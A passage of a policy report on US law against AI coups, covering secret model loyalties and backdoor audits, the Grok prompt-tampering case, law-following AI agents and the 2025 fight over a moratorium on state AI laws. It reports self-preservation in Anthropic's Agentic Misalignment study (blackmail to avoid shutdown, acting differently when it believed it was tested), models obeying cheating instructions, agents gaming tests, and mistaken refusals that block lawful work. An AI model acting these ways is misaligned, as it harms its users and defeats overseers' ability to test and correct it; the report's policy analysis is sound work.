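- **Independent audit.** The auditors should get the weights and the training data, since questioning alone has done so badly. The law could also list whom to test for, such as the developer's owners, its senior executives, the president and the main foreign powers, because auditors do better when they know whom to suspect.
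- **Published intended behavior.** A developer who states in writing whose instructions the model follows, and lies about it, gives prosecutors the false promise that fraud law requires.
- **A log of changes.** It should record who changed the model, when and how, and someone outside the company should hold a copy.

Some of these ideas already have support. IAPS recommends access controls, tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from, though as part of voluntary government standards. An early text of New York's RAISE bill (New York State Senate) counted a critical failure of the controls on modifying a frontier model as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. In a September 2026 coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asked the Senate to require independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would provide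 for third-party audits.

The duties would be weakest against the person who runs the company. He chooses the security staff and may also choose the auditor, and a fine for a missing log would do little to deter him if he expected to take over a country. The threat of prison might deter him more, and it would also apply to any engineer he asked for help. The duties would also do little about a model that anyone can download, because the developer's log would not record changes that other people make to the model.

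### A chatbot that shares its owner's views

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of his social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk had often made similar claims. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review.

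Two months later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behavior but said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

If xAI's explanation is right, the July incident would not be an offense, because nobody knowingly caused it. In May, somebody changed the instructions on purpose without users' knowledge. But a prosecutor would have to show that the change favored someone's interests, and spreading an opinion Musk shares probably would not be enough. Adding "or opinions" to the clause would create a constitutional problem, since the First Amendment generally protects an owner's right to publish slanted views.

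The duties would be more useful here. A log would show who changed the instructions in May, and xAI's promises after that incident resembled two of the four duties. Publishing the instructions did not prevent the July behavior, which xAI said had another cause. Users discovered that behavior because Grok displayed its searches.

### A government model customized in secret

Suppose a White House aide has a contractor adjust an intelligence agency's model to omit evidence against the president from its summaries, without telling the analysts who read them. The aide and the contractor have both committed the offense, even if the head of the agency approved, because they hid the change from the model's users. If the president had openly ordered the model to protect him, that would be a singular loyalty, and the clause would not apply.

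The attorney general, whom the president appoints, would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon them both. An audit might at least inform Congress, but FAI points out that every institution able to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch. It wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office or a new body outside the president's control. The evaluator would test commercial models as well as government ones and report to Congress.

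The aide might not have to ask, because AI companies depend on the executive branch for contracts, export licenses for the chips they use, and decisions on antitrust cases. FAI expects such companies to learn what their regulator prefers and act on it. A company that secretly biased its model to please the president would violate the clause, but an official who merely benefited would not.

FAI suggests that companies might welcome outside audits because they could truthfully tell an official who wanted a loyal model that auditors would detect the loyalty. Companies cannot honestly say that yet, because the best tool in the *AuditBench* test failed 42 percent of the time.

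### A foreign backdoor

If a foreign intelligence service planted a backdoor in an American model, the clause would apply, but so would existing laws against hacking and espionage. Finding the backdoor would matter more than punishing anyone, because the culprits would probably be abroad, beyond the reach of US prosecutors.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner does not need to be given the trigger in advance. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that it works only on backdoors that come from poisoned training data. A clean scan therefore does not prove that a model has no hidden loyalties.

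### The nearest bills

A web search found no introduced bill that names secret or hidden loyalties. The search did not cover Congress's own records, so such a bill may exist. The four closest bills all have sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| No Adversarial AI Act | Reps. John Moolenaar (R) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (D); Sens. Rick Scott (R) and Gary Peters (D) | June 2025 |
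| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R); Sen. Chuck Grassley (R), with Democratic cosponsors | May 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Mike Lawler (R) and Sara Jacobs (D) | March 2026 |
| AI Systems Transparency Act | Sens. Chris Coons (D), Katie Britt (R), Brian Schatz (D) and James Lankford (R) | September 2026 |

On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

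The No Adversarial AI Act would have the government list AI from foreign adversaries such as China and Russia, and would bar federal agencies from using it, with some exceptions. Because the ban is based on a model's origin, it would apply to listed models whether or not they had a hidden loyalty, and would not cover an American model with an undiscovered Chinese backdoor.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report violations of federal law or substantial dangers to public safety or national security. If secret loyalties were banned, reporting one would clearly qualify for protection, and an engineer who did so would not have to argue that the loyalty broke some other law or posed such a danger.

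Under H.R. 8094, developers of large models would have to publish information about the models' training data, how that data is governed and what the models are for. They would also have to describe their precautions on sensitive subjects such as elections and national security, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. A developer who had planted a loyalty would have to disclose it, leave it out of the published information or lie. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the rules, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. The bill also exempts fully open-source models. Beyer's stated concerns were errors and bias in matters such as loans, housing and medicine.

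The Senate bill also covers open-source models. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* reports that companies would have to disclose what data their models collect and how they prevent misuse and dangerous operation, and update these disclosures after substantial changes. The FTC would again enforce the requirements, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Senator Katie Britt's office reports that the same four senators wrote to AI companies in December 2025, comparing public reports on models to nutrition labels. Neither disclosure bill appears to require outside checks for loyalties that a company has chosen to hide.

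### Why foreign loyalties are easier to ban

Members of both parties can vote against Chinese backdoors without offending a donor or a president. The defense act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Another Senate bill, S. 5252, aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of American models. PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists the bill as bipartisan and in committee after its introduction in August 2026.

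A ban on loyalty to an American owner is hard to sponsor because it would regulate companies that lobby Congress and that members want to beat China. A ban on loyalty to an official is even harder to sponsor, because members of the president's party might seem to be accusing him, and the other party's support would strengthen that impression. The executive branch has good reason to search for models that favor China or their own developers, but FAI argues that the branch has no such incentive to look for models that favor it.

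A ban on foreign suppliers is also simpler to administer, because an agency can check a supplier's country against a list. Enforcing a ban on domestic loyalties requires evidence of what someone did to a model and why. American owners can invoke the First Amendment against a domestic ban, while a rule about what the government buys from China raises few First Amendment problems.

The easier ban does not cover the leaders of AI projects, whom Forethought considers the most dangerous people. An amendment to the NDAA could cover them by requiring every supplier of military AI to certify that its models serve no undisclosed interest, foreign or domestic. Members of Congress could support it as a measure against China, and an American owner who lied would face prosecution for making a false statement to the government. The amendment would cover an official who ordered the loyalty himself only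 if the officials who specify the model also had to sign the certificate.

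## 2025 to 2026: requiring AI agents to obey the law

Law-following AI agents are designed to refuse actions that break a defined set of laws, even when their user orders those actions. The idea is meant for cases where a president openly orders an agency's AI to put his wishes first, which a ban on secret loyalties would not stop. Cullen O'Keefe, now research director of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed it in a 2022 series of posts that began with *Law-Following AI 1*. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) turned it into a legal proposal. They argued that the law should impose duties on AI agents and, at least where agents do the government's work, require that they be designed to fulfill those duties.

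### Why punishment would not work

Officials obey the law partly because they respect it and partly because they fear prison or a lawsuit. An AI agent built only to serve its user, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman," has neither reason. It would break the law whenever the benefit to its user outweighed the harm its user risked if the crime were discovered.

An AI agent would also be a better accomplice than a person, because it would not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence and its user could erase its memory. It might even hide the crime from its user, so that he could truthfully deny knowing about it.

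In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing her race for reelection secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents find his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers. A soldier who received that order would have a legal duty to disobey it. The president might expect to escape punishment, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity would cover an assassination, but a president might order one anyway.

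Governments already screen the people and organizations they give power to. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. The FBI and the armed forces generally do not accept convicted felons. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise bar AI agents from sensitive government work unless someone has shown that they follow the law.

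A government cannot count on the market to supply agents that obey the law. Every legal limit on an agent makes it a little less useful to a customer who wants something illegal, so some customers will prefer henchmen if they can buy them.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an AI agent as a "legal actor," which means the law would attribute the agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it. A legal person, such as a citizen or a company, has both rights and duties, but the law often separates the two. Young children and some rivers, for example, have legal protections but few or no duties. Under the proposal, an AI agent would have duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues reason that anything able to understand a legal duty and adjust its behavior can reasonably have one. An ordinary knife can't do this, but if a knife could tell that its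 owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, the law might well require it to.

The authors mention slavery, the historical precedent for duties without rights, but reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a better legal parallel in Spanish law, which recognizes certain entities that are not legal persons. Spanish tax law, for example, imposes duties on an estate that no heir has yet accepted.

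*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) instead describes AI agents as "fundamentally software" and uses the law on human agents as a guide to which harms to prevent, rather than applying that law to the software directly. For preventing coups, the disagreement matters less than it seems. A statute could require developers and agencies to use only agents that refuse illegal orders, and it would not have to declare that the agents owe anyone a duty. People would also remain liable under O'Keefe's version, since he and his co-authors do not want an agent's duties to excuse its developer or user.

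A harder problem is that many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended. The paper suggests that a court could treat an agent as knowing whatever its user had typed into it, or use the agent's written reasoning as evidence. Legislators could also write a separate code for AI that left intent out. An agent would then violate the rule against fraud if it made false statements to get someone's money, regardless of what, if anything, went on inside it.

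### Which laws, and how sure the agent must be

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey some laws rather than all of them, with priority given to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that such a list would add anything, because an AI that did what people wanted would already follow any law that was obviously good. This objection is weak when applied to government AI, because the person whose wishes the agent follows may be the one planning a coup.

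The agent also needs a way to decide whether an action is legal. If it reasons from statutes and court decisions on its own, it may reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyers share and then act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore anything that could win a case without making the conduct legal, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Prediction also works badly for rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely to come before a court.

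Even a good prediction is uncertain, so someone has to set a threshold for how likely an action can be to break the law before an agent should refuse it. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents run some legal risk but do not propose a number. The threshold should probably depend on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent might reasonably send a benefit payment that had a 20 percent chance of being unlawful, because the agency could recover the money, but it should refuse to cut off parliament's electricity even if the chance were only 2 percent.

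When the agent finds that an order is illegal, it could warn the user, refuse, or report the order to someone else. A warning is enough to correct an honest mistake, but it won't stop an official who knows the order is illegal. Refusal stops that agent from helping, but the official can reword the order or try a different system. Reporting prevents him from trying again unnoticed, but it would also make officials reluctant to ask the agent legal questions, so a duty to report should cover only a few serious offenses.

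Legislators must also decide who can overrule a refusal. If the official can overrule it himself, the refusal is only a warning. If nobody can, an agent that misreads a statute could hold up lawful work for weeks. The power could go to a judge, or to a panel like the ones proposed for military AI if it included someone the president could not dismiss.

Most of these questions are still open. In August 2025, more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met to discuss them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas without presenting them as a consensus.

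### An order to audit the president's critics

In another example, a White House official tells an AI agent to have the IRS audit five named critics of the president. As in the charity example, the crime is a White House request to audit a particular taxpayer. *Internal Revenue Code § 7217* (2023) also bans such requests by cabinet secretaries other than the attorney general, and a willful violation carries up to five years in prison.

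An obedient agent sends the request. If it is also good at protecting its user, it describes the five names as a routine referral so that nobody at the IRS realizes they have to report the request.

A law-following agent must first decide whether the section applies to it, because the text names officials and employees, not software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law. A White House employee who passed on the five names probably would be, so the agent refuses. The official can still telephone the IRS, but then he commits the crime himself, and the employee who answers must report him or risk prison too.

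In a third version, the official tells the agent that government lawyers have approved the order. The agent should ask to see their opinion, since the official may be lying. Even a genuine opinion should not change the answer in this case, because a lawyer's approval is not one of Section 7217's three exceptions. Those exceptions are requests that a taxpayer makes and an official forwards, certain lawful requests for tax records, and written requests by the Treasury secretary that follow from a change in tax policy.

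Most statutes are less specific, so an agent's designers must decide whose interpretation it should follow. Executive agencies normally treat opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding. If the agent always deferred to that office, its safety would depend on lawyers the president had appointed. Never deferring, however, would put a model's reading of the law above the government's. One compromise would let the agent defer on ordinary questions but not on a short list of laws that protect elections, courts, legislators and political opponents. Only a court order could overrule a refusal based on those laws.

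The official could also get around the agent by asking it for a list of charities with late filings, without saying why, and then picking out the critics himself. An agent that saw only the first step would have no reason to refuse. Or he could ask the attorney general to make the request. The request would still be illegal if the White House prompted it, because the ban covers indirect requests, but the attorney general could make it on his own initiative without violating section 7217.

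The IRS may have its own AI agent. Section 7217 forbids the official's request but not the audits themselves. If that section were the only law on the IRS agent's list, the agent could report the official and still audit his five critics. The list would also have to include the First Amendment, which bars officials from punishing people for their political speech.

### What models do when someone tells them to break the rules

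Large AI companies already tell their models to obey the law. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 required its models to comply with applicable laws. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the models follow such instructions.

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4.5 from the same month, the model refused 85 to 99 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, depending on the test, and complied with 71 to 85 percent of those it was supposed to accept. But these tests covered what a chatbot would write, judged against the company's content policy. An agent with access to government systems can do far more damage, and the orders it receives may look like ordinary office work.

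An experiment that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2025 more closely resembled the audit order. Participants wrote instructions for either another person or a language model to report a result for them, in a die-rolling game or on a simulated tax return, and they earned more if the report was false. The models were far more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat completely. Adding a prohibition usually reduced the cheating but did not end it, and it worked best when it named the specific act. This suggests that an instruction to obey the law would protect the five critics less well than one that explicitly forbade White House requests for audits. The models were older than those now in use, and cheating in an experiment is not a crime, so the results are weak evidence of exact rates today.

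Agents can also break the law without being told to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of the runs. In another version, the researchers asked it to consider whether it was in a test. It tried blackmail in about 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in fewer than 7 percent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. The scenario was contrived, with few other ways for the model to avoid being shut down. But the gap between those two figures is a problem for anyone who wants to certify agents by testing them.

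Getting an AI agent to know the law is probably easier than getting it to follow the law when its user wants something else. GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly about 82 percent of the time on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, though it was less reliable at recalling the rules. Later models are much more capable and can look up a statute before they act.

### Liability, proof and other ways to enforce the duty

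The simplest policy is to let victims sue. A court could treat the use of an AI agent that isn't designed to obey the law as negligence in itself, or a statute could make the developer pay for harm that its agent caused by breaking the law. Congress could also authorize fines against those responsible, even when nobody was hurt.

However, lawsuits work badly against governments, as O'Keefe and colleagues show with the example of a prison. A warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and so damages his eyesight, can be sued under a federal civil rights law. That law applies only to a "person," so the prisoner could not use it against an AI system that ran the prison and did the same thing. The state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note, so the prisoner may get nothing. Congress could fix this by creating a right to sue the government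 for what its AI agents do. But a suit takes years, and a leader who has seized power may control the court that hears it.

For the most sensitive government work, O'Keefe and colleagues therefore prefer to let an agency use an agent only after the agent has reached a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that the test must include instructions to break the law. A licensing system for private companies could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom, so the longer paper considers milder duties for them, such as publishing which laws an agent follows and how reliably.

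*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) agrees that sanctions alone will fail but doubts that tests can solve the problem. AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, so an agent might learn to pass the test without learning to obey the law. Keeping the tests secret would help, as would making them so realistic that the agent could not distinguish them from real work. Agencies would also have to keep checking agents after deployment. As with audits for secret loyalties, the testers should be independent of the president.

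A law could also cancel the effects of an uncertified agent's actions. Courts can already set aside unlawful agency decisions. If a statute made every decision by an uncertified agent invalid, the five critics could stop their audits by showing that the agent had no certificate, without proving why the IRS had chosen them. Government agents could also refuse to deal with uncertified agents, and chips in government data centers could block them from running.

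Agencies must already include the truth-seeking rule in their contracts. An agency could also use its contracts to require AI agents to obey the law, without waiting for Congress, though a president could have that requirement removed.

### When the law is wrong, unclear or controlled by the leader

A leader with a majority in parliament can change the law, for example to pack the courts or rewrite election rules, and law-following AI agents would then obey the new version. The leader would still have to win the votes in public before the agents would act. Reinterpreting the law is quicker and may take only a memo. The Pentagon's 2026 demand that AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" raises the same difficulty, because the government is usually the first to decide what is lawful. An agent that predicted how independent courts would rule could resist a memo that misinterpreted the law, but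 only while the courts stayed independent.

Some people fear that law-following agents would enforce unjust laws without mercy. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that following the law limits what an agent does for its user and doesn't require it to police anyone. They expect less surveillance, because the state would have less reason to watch people whose agents it could trust. They also leave room for agents to weigh moral questions. These replies address the worry about private agents better than the worry about agents that work for the state. A clerk who dislikes a cruel but valid law may lose a file or delay a case, while an agent that replaced him would process every case by the deadline. A country that wants to keep that kind of mercy has to write it into the law or keep some human clerks.

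A law may also permit too much because legislators wrote it with only people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. An official may legally read a critic's public posts, and an agent might also break no law if it read every citizen's public posts and ranked those citizens by hostility to the president.

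Even experts are often unsure whether an action is legal. In May 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) argued in a letter to the Justice Department that section 7217 would forbid a settlement that stopped the IRS from examining the president's tax returns. The section mentions requests to end an audit but not settlements, so an AI agent asked to draft such a settlement would have to decide whether it counted as a request.

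*AI 2027*, a scenario quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave the matter to human soldiers. Staying out would help a plotter who controlled only a small part of the army and needed the rest to do nothing. An agent in doubt should at least keep doing its ordinary duties, such as guarding the parliament and letting its members in.

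Refusals could also stop an agency from functioning. Suppose an agency gives its agents a million instructions a day, of which 100 are illegal. If the agents refuse 99 percent of the illegal instructions and only 1 percent of the legal ones, they will block 99 illegal orders and 9,999 legal ones. About 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes, and officials would soon demand a way to turn refusals off. If a separate system reviewed each refusal and made errors at the same rate, independently of the first, only about 100 legal orders and 98 illegal ones would remain blocked each day, and the agency's lawyers could review those by hand. In practice, two models would often misread the same statute in the same way, so more legal orders would remain blocked.

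### A narrower duty

Forethought suggests a narrower requirement, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. An agent would refuse a few kinds of instructions, such as to keep legislators out of their chamber, arrest them to prevent a vote, falsify an election result or defy a final court judgment. It would not have to judge whether every payment or permit is legal.

Such orders are rare in honest government, so the duty would cause far fewer mistaken refusals. It would also be easier to test, since examiners could stage hundreds of variations on each kind of order. Members of both parties could probably agree on most of the list, at least before either party wanted to give any of the orders on it.

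However, the narrow duty would leave out many crimes. An agent with only this duty might carry out the audit of five critics, which is a crime but does not overturn the constitution. A patient leader could weaken his opponents through many such acts without ever giving an order on the list. Forethought concedes that it is hard to assess whether an action undermines the constitutional order. Leaders who attack that order also tend to claim that they are saving it, as Yoon did when he declared martial law. The list should therefore describe acts, such as blocking the doors of parliament, rather than motives, so that an agent does not have to decide who is defending the constitution.

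The two duties can be combined. Every government AI agent could have the narrow duty, with no exceptions that the executive branch could grant on its own. Agents that work in tax enforcement, policing, intelligence and the military could also have to follow the specific statutes that govern those jobs, including section 7217.

### The closest legislative texts

The closest texts O'Keefe and colleagues found in early 2025 all put duties on developers. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the most powerful models would have to consider when assessing risks. It defined lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Bills in New York and Illinois, like a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined serious harm or risk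 to include certain conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a human did it.

A Rhode Island bill, H 5224, came closest to treating the AI as a legal actor. It would have made developers of certain models pay for injuries to third parties whenever the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. The victim would not have had to show that the developer was careless. But the bill would have applied only after someone was hurt. Neither it nor any of the other texts would have barred a government from using an agent that obeyed illegal orders.

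Forethought's 2026 list of policy ideas still presents law-following AI as a proposal that needs work. It calls for further work to settle which laws agents should follow, how they should judge legality, and where the law should require agents to be law-following. It does not mention a bill that would impose such a requirement.

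## May to December 2025: the moratorium on state AI laws and its 99–1 defeat

Most of the proposals that came closest to requiring AI systems to follow the law were from state legislatures. States can act when Congress does not, but they can address only some of the dangers. The Constitution does not let states regulate the federal government, so New York cannot tell the Pentagon how many officers must approve a drone strike. But it can regulate companies that do business there, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. If one large state required audits of AI models for secret loyalties, the army and the IRS might end up buying audited models too.

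In May 2025, House Republicans tried to stop the states from enforcing such laws for ten years.

### The ban in the House budget bill

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put the moratorium into a bill that contained much of President Trump's tax and spending program. He released the text on May 11. An amendment to remove the moratorium failed in committee, Tech Policy Press reported. On May 14, the committee approved its part of the bill 30–24, along party lines. According to The Markup (2025), state legislators had considered almost 600 AI bills that year, and Guthrie argued that the country needed to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

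The U.S. House of Representatives passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. For ten years, the House version would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though states could still have passed such laws. Automated decision systems included statistical models that produce a score or recommendation and materially influence a human decision, so the ban would have covered software much simpler than a chatbot.

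One of the bill's two exceptions was for laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits. Such a law also could not impose any substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed it too, or a general law imposed it equally on comparable software without AI. Because the text joined these conditions with "and," an ordinary consumer protection law would have failed the first one and not qualified. A court might still have let such a law stand by deciding that it did not regulate AI.

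The other exception, which IAPP reports was added late, covered any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have imprisoned a chief executive for planting a secret loyalty in a model, but could not have fined his company for skipping an audit or failing to log changes to the model. Rhode Island's proposal to make developers pay for injuries their models cause would also have been unenforceable, because it relied on civil liability. A legislature could have avoided the ban by making a missed audit a crime, but many legislators would hesitate to jail people for that. The ban would thus have blocked the laws most likely to expose a secret loyalty before anyone used it.

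### Broadband money and the Byrd rule

The bill used budget reconciliation, which allows tax and spending measures to pass the Senate without the 60 votes otherwise needed. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they do not affect the budget or if their effect on it is merely incidental to some other purpose, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, judges whether a provision complies. The House moratorium would probably have failed this test, because suspending state laws neither raises nor spends federal money.

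Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the outright ban with a conditional grant. His June 5 version offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI regulations, according to Roll Call (2025). The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. The parliamentarian found on June 21 that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, CFO Dive reported. The text now called the moratorium a "temporary pause," but it still lasted ten years.

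Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, disagreed about how much money was at stake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz described an "optional" $500 million program and said participating states could keep technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection. By his account, a state that wanted to keep its AI laws could decline the new money.

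In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. The federal government had already committed the money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. The bill blocked each state from doing so until it certified that it would comply with the pause. It also let the Commerce Department take money back from a state and reissue it under the new conditions. Utah, which had laws on disclosing the use of chatbots, could have lost access to $317 million even if it never asked for a share of the $500 million.

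She was an opponent, but she was not alone in this reading. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation also told Axios (2025) that the pause covered the whole program. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) had reported that Cruz's first text included the power to take money back. Courts might eventually have sided with Cruz, but until then a governor would have had to decide whether to risk hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI law.

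### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. In the last days of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws, including some that protect children and artists.

The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, objected that states might still be unable to enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to save. A law against voice cloning has to burden the software that clones voices, and a company could ask a court to find that burden undue. The burden condition would also have been a serious problem for a state that tried to fit an audit requirement into one of the exemptions.

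Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of June 30. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She also said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy.

She then offered an amendment to strike the whole section, with Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz withdrew the five-year compromise, so the Senate never voted on it. Early on July 1, during an all-night series of votes on amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the section. Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who had cosponsored the PREPARED for AI Act, cast the only vote to keep it.

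### Who was on each side

The moratorium's opponents agreed on little else. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against it, according to PBS. Cantwell said in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) that 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. Populist conservatives such as the lawyer Mike Davis thought it favored companies they distrusted, and MarketBeat's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* describes their fight with Republicans who wanted the industry to grow faster. Democrats opposed it as an attack on consumer protection. Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators against it.

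One of those parents, Megan Garcia of Florida, made the opponents' strongest argument. She said that without federal action, the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity." The proposal would have suspended state rules for years without replacing them with federal ones. For coup prevention, this was the decisive objection, because there was no federal law on secret loyalties to take the place of a state one.

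On the other side, OpenAI, Meta and Google had argued that state rules would hamper AI (Insurance Journal, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, supported the moratorium. Cruz said that Trump backed the five-year deal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI* records support from the trade associations of manufacturers and retailers. Their members mostly use AI rather than build it, but they sell across state lines and did not want 50 sets of rules.

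Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the same case on constitutional grounds, telling the Associated Press (via MarketBeat) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. If developers build one model for the whole country, the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Small companies also find it harder than Google does to follow dozens of different laws. But these are arguments for a federal standard, which the moratorium did not contain.

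### Why 99 senators voted the same way

The moratorium's supporters had probably lost before the vote began. Democrats and allied independents held 47 seats. Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment to strike it, and News From The States reported that three more Republicans, Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson, were expected to oppose the moratorium. That made 52 expected votes to strike, enough for the simple majority required. Rand Paul had also signed a letter against the provision. The remaining senators would have gained nothing by voting to keep it, and doing so would have put an unpopular position on their record.

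Republican leaders also needed every vote they had for the wider bill, so they could not risk losing a senator over AI. Later that day the Senate split 50–50 on the bill, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

Cruz voted to strike his own provision. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse. Moreno also voted to strike, though he had argued in May for a single federal rule. Tillis voted to keep the moratorium but opposed Trump's wider bill, so he was not voting to please the president.

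The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium had little in common, as their later words and actions confirm. Cantwell said on the night of the vote that it would allow Congress to work on a national framework. In September 2025, Cruz introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. The same month, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced AI to government testing before release. In December, Cruz stood beside Trump as he signed an order against state AI laws, and six days later Markey introduced a bill to block federal funding for the order. Blackburn also outlined a federal AI bill that month that would override some state laws.

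The 99–1 vote is good evidence that the Senate would not suspend state AI laws for ten years with broadband grants at risk and no federal standard in return. It is weak evidence that senators want states to regulate AI developers, and almost no evidence of whether they would accept preemption as part of a federal law. The House vote is also a poor measure of support for the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, which passed by one vote, but said in June that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

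### The second attempt, in the defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the NDAA. Trump publicly urged Congress to put a single federal standard into that bill or pass it separately. Neither chamber had included preemption in its own version, so leaders would have had to add it during the final negotiations.

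Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, so supporters no longer had to disguise a rule about state law as a condition on a grant. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had only 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven senators from the other side. Governors and state legislators of both parties again objected.

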